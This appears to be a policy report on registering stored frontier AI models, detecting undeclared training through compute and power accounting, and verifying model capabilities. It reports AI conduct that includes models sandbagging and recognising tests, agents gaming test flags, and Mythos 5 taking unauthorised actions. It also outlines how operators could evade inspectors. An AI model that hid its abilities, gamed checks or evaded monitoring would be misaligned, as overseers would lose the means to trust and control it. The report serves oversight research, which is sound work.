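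For an idle model, at most six of the 15 items could have informative answers, and three of those depend on tests that the developer ran before storing it. Charnock and colleagues wrote the list for models doing privileged work, so a register that copied it would miss much of what matters about a stored model. No item specifically covers how the company protects stored weights, as Executive Order 14110 did. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how many internal deployments a company has but gave that lower priority, whereas the number of models is basic information for a register.

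Some of the information in a register would be trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that describing how an internal model relates to public ones could reveal a new pre-training run well before release. They suggest giving such details to regulators first and publishing them after a short delay. McKernon and colleagues would let only approved officials read the register, but anyone could check whether a particular model was on it. For an unreleased model, this check could confirm that a secret project exists, so the public search should cover only released models.

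A register could also encourage companies to race. If a company learned that a rival had a much stronger model in-house, or had moved most of its computing to internal research, it might cut safety work to catch up. The usual answer is to keep filings confidential, which is reasonable between companies, since they already compete on rumours and announcements. Confidentiality does less to stop governments from racing. The Commerce Department planned to use its reports partly to decide whether it needed to "stimulate development" of powerful models. The law creating a register could allow officials to use it only for safety and security, though this would be hard to enforce.

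### Keeping the entry current

The Commerce Department wanted quarterly reports. McKernon and colleagues thought this would put constant pressure on developers for little extra information and preferred two updates a year. Charnock and colleagues recommend an update whenever a company's use of internal models changes significantly, or every 90 days if that comes sooner.

A fixed reporting schedule is easy to enforce, but nearly every update on an idle model would read "no change". Officials need to know quickly when something does change, so a developer should report within days when staff start using a stored model, train it further, copy it to another site, give more people access to it, suspect a theft or delete it. Between such events, a one-line confirmation every quarter that nothing has changed would be enough.

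Models in constant use are harder to track because, as Kwon and Casper note, they may never have a fixed version. A register could require a new entry when staff begin to rely on a changed version for real work, though the developer would still have some room to decide when a change had become a new version.

### A sample entry

Suppose the developer from the legal example, which finishes its model on 1 February 2027, calls it Alder-1 and puts it into storage. Over the next seven months the company makes two more models from it and deletes the original. By September the entry looks like this:

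| | Alder-1 | Alder-2 | Alder-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date declared | 1 February 2027 | 10 March 2027 | 5 May 2027 |
| Origin | New pre-training run | Alder-1, fine-tuned for AI research | Distilled from Alder-2 |
| Computing for this step | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Parameters | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 50 billion |
| File size | 2 terabytes | 2 terabytes | 100 gigabytes |
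| Start of hash | 9f3a | 41c8 | d07b |
| Refusal training | Yes | Removed | None |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Hacking, January | Hacking and biology, March | None yet |
| Copies | 2, now deleted | 3 | 1 |
| People who can copy the weights | 6 until deletion | 14 | 9 |
| Status | Deleted 1 September | Internal use | Idle |

On 1 February the entry has only its first column, with "idle" as the status. It records how many copies exist and how many people have access, but no addresses or names. McKernon and colleagues count the locations of hardware and the identities of people with access among the most hazardous things a register could reveal. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers describe their defences against malicious insiders only in a confidential annex for regulators, because the details could guide such insiders.

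The addresses and names could stay at the company, where inspectors could read them. A thief who broke into the register would still learn which models were worth stealing and which had few guards. This risk is serious because one break-in would expose every developer's list. The US already accepts a similar risk with the Federal Select Agent Program, which keeps a national database of organizations that handle certain dangerous substances, including who has access to them and how they are secured. Inspectors confirm the information, and key staff undergo background checks.

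On 10 March the company makes Alder-2 by fine-tuning a copy of Alder-1 for AI research and removing its refusal training. This takes about 2 percent of the computing used for the original run. Under the 20 percent rule, Alder-2 might have needed only a name in the register, but it is the more dangerous version because it refuses nothing and staff are using it. The company now also has to fill in the usage items on Charnock and colleagues' list, such as which tasks the model does and how long it works without human steering.

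On 5 May the company trains Alder-3 on Alder-2's answers. This takes less than 0.3 percent of the computing used to train Alder-1, so a register with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss the new model. Officials can't tell from its hash that it came from Alder-2, and they know this only because the company told them. The blank test result also matters, because nobody yet knows which of Alder-2's abilities the small model has picked up.

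On 1 September the company deletes both copies of Alder-1. Officials change the status but keep the column, including the hash, so that they can recognise an unaltered copy if one turns up later. The entry stays open because Alder-2 still has most of what Alder-1 learned.

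## How could inspectors find an undeclared model?

A register relies on developers to declare their models honestly, and inspectors who suspect that one is missing are unlikely to find the file. A trillion-parameter model fits on one drive, which anyone can encrypt, copy or carry out of the building. To show that no such file exists, inspectors would have to search every drive the company could reach, in every country.

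Training a model is much harder to hide than storing one, because a run of 10^26 FLOP keeps 100,000 modern chips busy for about a month. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose that inspectors account for the use of AI chips, which are bulky and specialised. Data and algorithms are harder to track because they take up little space, and electricity because it has many other uses. If declared work explains nearly everything the chips did, they can't also have done a large secret run. If it doesn't, inspectors can ask what the unexplained work produced.

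### The nuclear balance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, uses the same kind of accounting for uranium and plutonium. At the end of each period, inspectors take a plant's opening stock, add what came in, and subtract what went out and what is still there. Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200, ships 150 and has 545 at the end. Then 500 + 200 − 150 − 545 leaves 5 kilograms unaccounted for. The difference could come from measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft, and inspectors have to find out which.

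Large plants are a problem for this method. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A plant that handled 8 tonnes a year and measured it to within 1 percent could lose 80 kilograms without showing a clear discrepancy. The agency therefore also watches the material directly. It has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in place, according to IAEA figures that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes in support of a draft treaty.

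AI needs two balances, one for the chips and one for the work they do.

| | Plutonium | Chips | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Material measured at the start | Chips counted at the start | None |
| Additions | Material produced or delivered | Chips bought | Operations the chips performed |
| Removals | Material shipped out | Chips sold or destroyed | Operations that declared work explains |
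| Closing stock | Material measured at the end | Chips counted at the end | None |
| Difference | Missing material | Missing chips | Unexplained work |

Nobody can save computing time, because a chip that sits idle on Monday can't do twice as much on Tuesday. The computing balance therefore has no opening or closing stock.

### From counting chips to explaining the remainder

Inspectors first need to know how many chips exist. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed tracking each chip from factory to owner and recording the owner in a directory. This is feasible because few factories can make such chips (fewer than two dozen in 2023). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain each have only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between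 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Chips that companies bought before tracking began are harder to count. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

The second step is to log the chips' work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the usual formula for measuring it: peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a chip achieves. Cloud companies already keep much of the necessary information in billing records and in logs of who used which machines.

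Inspectors then match the total to the work the developer has declared. The final training runs of released models take up only a small part of a developer's research computing, so it also has to declare its experiments, its production of training data and its service to customers. Otherwise, these activities would look suspicious.

The last step is to investigate whatever remains. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification first and then, if necessary, conducting a focused investigation, monitoring more closely or temporarily shutting down the chips.

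### How much an error can hide

Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second (about that of an H100), and achieves 40 percent utilisation. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so the chips perform:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

If inspectors can account for this work only to within 5 percent, they could miss about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but less than a sixth of the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. With a million chips, they could miss about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for a run above the American threshold.

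| | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Work in 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Hidden by a 5% error | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Largest error that rules out a secret 10^26 run | 32% | 3.2% |
| Largest error that rules out a secret 10^25 run | 3.2% | 0.32% |

An operator could also spread a training run over several periods. With 100,000 chips and a 5 percent error each quarter, it could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 19 months, although the model might be out of date by then.

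Utilisation is the hardest part of the formula to check. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. If the operator in the example claimed 40 percent but achieved 50, it could hide 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, five times as much as the 5 percent error allows.

One of their remedies is to assume that declared work ran about as efficiently as it could have, and to ask how the operator used the remaining chip time. The operator's chips were active for 216 million chip-hours in the 90 days. At 50 percent utilisation, the declared work needed only 173 million, so the operator would have to explain the other 43 million. This would expose the lie, but an honest operator with mediocre software would have the same gap. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such operators technical help to reach the assumed efficiency.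 That might work between a company and its own regulator, but rival governments may not want to help each other train AI faster.

### Checking what the chips worked on

Under Shavit's proposal, which does not depend on an exact total, software built into each chip would interrupt the chip at random moments, about once every ten days, and copy the part of the model then in its memory. The chip would keep a hash of the copy, and the operator would store the copy itself. The moments have to be random, or the operator could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

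Inspectors would later choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the operator would have to produce a training transcript containing the run's data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. A hash without a matching transcript would be evidence of an undeclared run.

Inspectors would not need to examine many chips. Suppose a rule forbids training beyond 10^26 FLOP and an operator secretly continues to 2 × 10^26. Only copies of the model saved during the second half of training prove a violation. To finish that half in 30 days, even at full speed, the operator needs 39 percent of its 100,000 chips. Each of those chips has a 95 percent chance of saving at least one copy in that time, so a randomly chosen chip has about a 37 percent chance of holding proof. By Shavit's formula, inspecting six chips gives a better than 90 percent chance of catching the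 violation. If the operator had a million chips, inspectors would need to examine 62.

Sampling therefore works much better than the computing balance for large operators. Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors could detect training runs of 10^25 FLOP if the world had 10 million chips. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The main difficulty is that an operator could fake a transcript. Shavit adapts a technique called proof of learning to check for this. The inspectors pick two neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training between them and see whether the result is close to the second checkpoint. They can't expect an exact match, because small hardware differences change the result. They also can't repeat the whole run, because that would cost as much as the original. Other researchers have since found ways to fool the first version of proof of learning. Shavit's inspectors would face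 a harder case, because the operator knows the true history of the run and might spend more on a convincing fake than the original run cost.

Shavit suggests two defences. The operator could record a hash of its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will copy. It could also be required to start every run from random numbers that inspectors can reproduce, which would prevent it from passing off one long run as several short ones. Nobody has proved that these defences are sufficient. The first also fits reinforcement learning poorly, because the model generates much of its training data during the run. This gap is serious because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

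The proposal also requires special software and security features in the chips. Many older chips lack these features, and Shavit expected that some chips would need exemptions because their owners use them for other work, such as climate modelling.

### Measuring power from outside

Researchers have since looked for evidence that inspectors could collect with their own instruments. A training run on many chips alternates about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, so its power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm that answering customers' requests does not produce.

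Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a data centre's power supply could pick up this rhythm. In their simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator made no effort to hide them, with false alarms 1 percent of the time. Of the eight ways of hiding they then tried, only drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle was effective. It hid the training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but monitoring over a whole day still detected at least 87 percent of such runs. In small-scale experiments, this disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computing to produce an equally good model.

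However, the test only covers sites whose main job is secretly training, which is narrower than what inspectors would need to detect. The simulated data centre also runs smaller training jobs in the background, which together draw about 5 percent of peak power, and the method treats them as normal. A secret run small enough to fit within a 5 percent accounting error would look like part of that background. Inspectors would probably need meters on individual racks or servers to find it.

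Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured much closer to the chip, recording the electric current that a real graphics processor drew while idle, training and answering requests. A program trained only on examples of permitted work flagged at least 99.9 percent of the periods of forbidden training, including those the tester had tried to disguise. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, usually within seconds.

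This result is impressive, but the method would be hard to use on a large scale. The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate, monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 270,000 false alarms a day. The operator could also defeat the method by secretly training a model while the inspectors recorded their sample of permitted work. The program would then treat training as normal and raise no alarm.

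Power readings also can't identify every kind of work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that climate simulations and financial modelling can look like AI training unless inspectors have other evidence. Data traffic could provide some of that evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so the operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. This could help at known sites, but not at secret ones.

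*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is the broadest assessment of these methods. It concludes that governments could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. Governments would need to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked, where they could run tests without exposing company or state secrets. The two power tests make part of this plan more plausible, but one used simulated data and the other measured current at a single processor. Neither shows that the method works in a real data centre whose operator is trying to cheat.

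### Models that accounting can't find

Even perfect accounting would miss some models, because their owners did not need a large training run after the accounting began.

One way to make such a model is distillation, which means training it on another model's answers. In the sample register, training Alder-3 this way took 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 0.1 percent of what 100,000 chips do in a quarter, or one fiftieth of the 5 percent error. A hundred chips could do it in less than three months. Producing the answers also takes computing, but inspectors might easily mistake that for ordinary use by customers. The best safeguard is to know about the larger model and to ask what its owner has made from it.

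Accounting can't find stolen copies, because the thief never trained the model and the thief's accounts would balance. Shavit acknowledges that people could copy the weights from an illegal run undetectably, and leaves that problem aside. If the thief runs the model, inspectors might notice unexplained computing, but the use of a few servers would fall within the margin of error.

A developer could also divide one large run among many sites. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that customers could split their work among several cloud companies, so the companies would have to share information. Shavit notes that a government could likewise make several firms each contribute a few chips, and suggests treating all the world's chips as one pool. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that training across many sites will soon cost little extra.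 If so, inspectors would have to check small data centres too.

Scher and colleagues would require countries to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. A developer that needed 100,000 H100s would have to divide them among at least 6,250 sites to avoid declaring them. Buying and connecting so many chips would also leave traces.

The largest gap in this accounting is models trained before it begins. If it began in 2027, inspectors would learn nothing from it about a model trained in 2026, even if the developer still had the model. No inspector would have measured the opening stock, which would include every frontier model that already existed.

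### Declaring the opening stock

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, dealt with a similar problem. Its members had made chemical weapons for decades before inspections began. Each country must therefore declare its existing weapons and the plants that made them within 30 days of joining. Scher and colleagues report that members have declared 97 production facilities and that inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them.

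If developers must submit an opening declaration of their existing models, leaving a model out breaks the rules, whatever its age. A developer caught with an unlisted model then cannot excuse it by saying that it trained the model before the rules began. However, the declaration does not prove that nothing is missing.

Checking old models would be harder than checking old weapons or plutonium. When North Korea made its first nuclear declaration in 1992, IAEA inspectors took samples that suggested it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. A model file contains no comparable physical evidence. A model's knowledge of recent events can show that its training continued until at least a certain date, but not how many other models its developer made.

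Inspectors could try to reconstruct a developer's past computing use from chip purchases, cloud bills and old usage logs. These records might show that the developer once had enough computing for a large undeclared run. They could seldom prove that the run took place, because experiments used so much of the computing and companies had no duty to keep full records of those experiments.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

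Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published their draft treaty in November 2025. It aims to prevent the development of superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and the other members would accept the same limits.

The draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would let people keep using existing models but cap further training on each at 10^23 FLOP per run. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models that had already exceeded the 10^24 limit by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of these models, so a ban on using them would be impossible to enforce.

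This solution works for models that are already public, but less well for a private stockpile. The draft gives countries 120 days to submit a register of their larger groups of chips, with updates every 90 days. The register would list the chips' locations and serial numbers, but not AI models. A company could keep an undeclared model as long as it did not train it further beyond the limits.

Even within the limits, a developer could make important changes to a model without reporting them, because runs below 10^22 FLOP are exempt. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is enough to fine-tune a trillion-parameter model on about 1.7 billion tokens, assuming it uses all its parameters for each one. Removing the model's refusal training would probably take far less than that.

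The draft also depends on existing models being fairly harmless to run. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, running such models was not obviously likely to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much. A year later, AI agents were doing a large share of OpenAI's research. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, a treaty has to control its use as well as its training. This is a strong reason to add an opening declaration of models to the declaration of chips.

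### Asking the people who know

Former and current staff may be the best source of information about a model trained before accounting began. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects typically involve hundreds of people. Only one of them may know where a drive is, but researchers know what they trained, managers know what they approved, and data-centre staff know when the machines were busy. They may remember an old run even if the company has destroyed its records.

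Baker and colleagues suggest sending relevant employees on regular visits to an office that the inspectors control. All visits would last equally long, so the company could not use their length to identify a whistleblower. Employees could check the parts of the company's declaration that describe their own work and tell inspectors about anything wrong or missing. Inspectors could offer rewards, but only for reports they had confirmed by other means, which would discourage false accusations.

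Such a programme would have to protect all staff, not only the risk managers singled out in the California and Illinois laws. A company could also split up a secret project so that few employees understood the whole, or staff it with people it expected to stay loyal.

Interviews can help even when nobody wants to report anything, because inspectors can ask several people the same narrow questions and compare the answers. IAEA inspectors already interview plant operators during some visits. Baker and colleagues think reliable lie detectors would make interviews more useful, but they do not recommend developing the technology because governments could abuse it.

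Governments can also use their intelligence services, which do not need the developer's cooperation. The IAEA has used satellite images and documents from its members, for instance to uncover undeclared enrichment in Iran. But other countries may not trust evidence they can't check, and the country that supplies it may not want to reveal its sources or methods.

A credible report could lead to a surprise inspection. Under the draft agreement, a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But every member of the treaty's Executive Council would have to agree, and its only initial members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote against it within 12 hours.

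Twenty-four hours is more than enough time to copy a model to another country and wipe the original drive. The draft would let officials search people and vehicles leaving the site, but those searches would not stop someone from sending a copy over the internet. It would be much harder to remove thousands of chips in a day, or to prepare hundreds of employees to tell the same false story about what those chips had done.

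## How can a stored model's capabilities be verified?

Inspectors who have found a stored model, or read its entry in a register, still need to know what it can do. Nobody can tell this by looking at the weights, so someone has to run the model on test tasks. Success shows that the model has the ability, provided it didn't exploit a flaw in the test, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have been given unclear instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

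A score can also be too high if the model cheats. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. Testers can catch much of this by checking how a model reached its answer, but failures are harder to interpret. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Someone who steals the weights can also keep trying, and at a success rate of 10 percent, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one success.

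*Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a guide to the charts that companies publish with new models, describes a score as depending on the model, its settings, the scoring method and the harness, which is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. The settings and harness can improve while the model is in storage, so the record of its capabilities can become outdated even though the weights file and its hash are unchanged.

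### What the same weights can gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, made an early estimate of how much models gain from techniques applied after the main training run, including better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. For each technique surveyed, they estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques matched a more than fivefold increase in compute, and some a more than twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. On those figures, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could match an unimproved model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws.

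More recent measurements also show large gains. The Last Ones, a test from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with weak defences. AISI researchers report in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens per attempt. AISI reports that the model averaged 16 steps with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. The weights were the same, so this gain of about 60 percent came from the larger token budget.

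Further training can make a stored model far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o from 2024 and o3 from 2025. Before the later stages of training, the two were about equally good at predicting text. But on an index that combines many tests of ability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. This suggests that a base model stored in 2024 could have become far more capable a year later, though it doesn't prove that both models were trained from the same weights. Reinforcement learning on that scale takes a lot of computing power, so the developer could do it more easily than a thief could.

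### An evaluation protocol

A useful test record has to show which model the testers examined and how hard they tried. Nobody has tested Alder-3, the small distilled model in the sample register. Suppose testers examine it in October 2027.

| Step | Record for Alder-3 |
|---|---|
| Variant | The file whose hash begins d07b, loaded on the testers' own machine |
| Safeguards | No filters, and no refusal training to remove |
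| Elicitation effort | 20 runs at 10 million tokens and 20 at 100 million, with the best available tools, before and after fine-tuning on similar tasks |
| Best average score | 8 of 32 steps at the smaller budget, 12 at the larger |
| Margin | 4 steps, the gain from the tenfold increase in budget |
| Recorded capability | At least 12 steps, but treated as 16 |
| Next test | January 2028, or sooner if a trigger occurs |

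The testers need their own machine because a developer could otherwise connect them to a weaker model. They should also test each finished version separately. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, whereas the first checkpoint AISI tested completed it in three. The later checkpoint also solved an industrial control test that no earlier model had passed. With so few attempts, chance could explain part of the difference. Still, a register that listed both checkpoints as one model would have recorded only the lower figure.

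Testers should run the tests without the classifiers that protect customers, since a thief would not have to use them. They should also undo any refusal training, or use a helpful-only version if the developer has one, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

Testers should test a stored model in every dangerous field, including those its developer didn't train it for. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that, according to AISI, hacking ability is increasingly emerging as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A model built to prove theorems may therefore need a hacking test too.

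The margin covers improvements that nobody has made yet. For Alder-3, it is based on the assumption that the next tenfold increase in budget, or an equivalent improvement in technique, would add as many steps as the last one did. This is a rough guess because later steps may be harder and a new training method could add many more. A margin of zero would be a worse guess, since it would be right only if the testers had found the model's best possible performance on their first try.

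Officials also have to decide what to do when the results are unclear. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level. The same rule would suit stored models. If a model's score plus the margin reaches a danger threshold, the developer should protect the weights as if the model had crossed it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a new assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, measured in calendar time because the company had no better measure. Six months now looks long for a highly capable model, and three would match the register's quarterly confirmations. A model should also be retested after any further training, before staff start to use it, and ahead of schedule if a new technique greatly raises the scores of similar models.

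Testing a stored model is risky because testers have to run it, often with its safeguards off. The July attack on Hugging Face began in such a test. Officials could limit retests by using a released model from the same family as a guide. If a new harness raised the released model's score by five steps, they could provisionally raise the stored model's rating by the same amount without running it.

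### The Astra network test

AISI's most demanding test to date followed much of this procedure. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes how the two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, which belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and deliberately left no route for an attacker to find. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

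The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated protection on each machine and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login details. It had to recover the scrambled password of the research section's main administrator account, which would give it control of the Windows systems there. AISI told the models this goal but gave them no hints. The models had no internet access, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were turned off.

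| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | July 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| Successes in completed runs | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95 percent confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 percent under these conditions.

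Several conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a wrongly configured router let them fake connections from inside the network, so they reached protected services without breaking into an outward-facing machine. No security staff were watching. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' main password protections because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September onwards. Real companies usually have larger networks and rely on cloud services, which Zero Energy does not include.

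AISI expects that a better harness, a larger budget or a human helper could improve the results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes the institute's view that the models' abilities "likely exceed what we have shared". The result is a minimum for what the models can do for an attacker who already has a foothold in a network like this one, but not for one who starts outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately.

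AISI, a government body, tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released it, and established in those four days that the model had a dangerous ability. That speed is encouraging for anyone who wants to check unreleased models, although building the test had taken much longer.

### How quickly a rating ages

Before April 2026, no publicly released model had completed The Last Ones. Mythos Preview then did so in three of ten attempts, averaging 22 of the 32 steps. Five months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which later solved the much harder Zero Energy in every completed run. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would do this. It had been raising its forecasts of hacking ability throughout the year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, but models still improved faster than it forecast.

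The security firm Irregular found a similar jump in tests on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. OpenAI released the two models about two months apart. Neither solved any challenge in the most difficult group, so this test, unlike Zero Energy, can still measure further improvement.

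These comparisons show that an old rating can mean little, although they involve different weights and so don't measure how much a stored model improves with age. A March 2026 entry reading "failed the hardest available test" would refer to a test that models now pass. The new models can also help improve the old ones. A developer could fine-tune a stored model on records of Astra's successful attacks, and some of the ability might carry over, as it does in distillation.

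### Models that hide their abilities

Sandbagging, or performing below true ability on a test, is a harder problem than weak elicitation because better prompts may not solve it. The best evidence on detection comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), an experiment involving AISI researchers. One team prepared five models, training some of them to underperform in certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones.

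Methods based only on the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models could convincingly imitate a weaker model. Methods based on signals inside the network were more promising but could raise false alarms. Further training recovered the hidden ability best. After training on a single correct demonstration of a task, the sandbagging models performed at their full level. Honest models sometimes improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

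This last weakness matters little for a register, which needs to record what the model can do, not whether it had been sandbagging. If training raises the score, officials can record the higher one. A bigger limitation is that testers need a correct demonstration. They had none for Zero Energy before Astra solved it, since even the expert reviewers had found no complete route. The method could therefore fail for the abilities that matter most, those beyond what any person or earlier model has shown. The experiment also used models that researchers had trained to sandbag, and a model that learned to do so by itself might hide its ability differently.

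A model must recognise a test before it can deliberately perform differently on it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

AISI has since studied test recognition in a more realistic setting. After Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in an AISI test, the institute replayed the scenario with several Claude models. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often and more often said they were being tested. These counts cannot show whether newer models behave better in general or only when they notice a test. They also measure willingness to attack, so they are not evidence that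 any Claude model hid its hacking ability.

Testers can compare the test scores of a model in internal use with its everyday work. If the model writes excellent code for staff but fails a simple programming test, it would deserve a closer look. A stored model does no everyday work, so testers have only its test scores and must rely more on further training to check what it can do.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

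Because tests of specific skills are so easy to outgrow, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more general measure in November 2026. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that developers should compare models by how well they predict text. The test uses text that the model did not see in training. For each token, testers note the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. They then calculate

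log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability given to each correct one. Perplexity itself is e raised to this power. Researchers also call the log-perplexity of a newly pre-trained model its pre-training loss, and a lower figure means better predictions.

OpenAI measures how well its models predict its own code, with lower scores being better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 percent at 0.99 to 47 percent at 0.76, a seemingly modest improvement for so large a gain in ability.

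Perplexity is useful for checking unreleased models because a developer can measure it straight after pre-training, before the model learns to act as an agent. The model only has to process a fixed text, so nobody has to turn off its safeguards and let it attack a network. Perplexity also reaches its limit less easily than a test on which strong models all score near 100 percent.

Log-perplexity could also give early warning of new abilities. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses OpenAI's data and finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. OpenAI's unreleased November model had reached 0.732, and at the recent rate the fall from there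 to 0.70 would take about two and a half months.

### Comparing one company with another

Pachocki acknowledges that companies' figures are hard to compare because the companies use different test texts and training data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports the same objection from Microsoft's AI chief.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Suppose one model splits a text into 250 tokens and scores 0.80 per token, while another splits it into 200 tokens and scores 0.95. The first has the better (lower) score per token, but its total is 200 (250 × 0.80) and the second model's is 190 (200 × 0.95), so the second predicted the text better. Dividing each total by the number of characters in the text would correct for this difference, but regulators would still need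 a shared test text that no developer had trained on.

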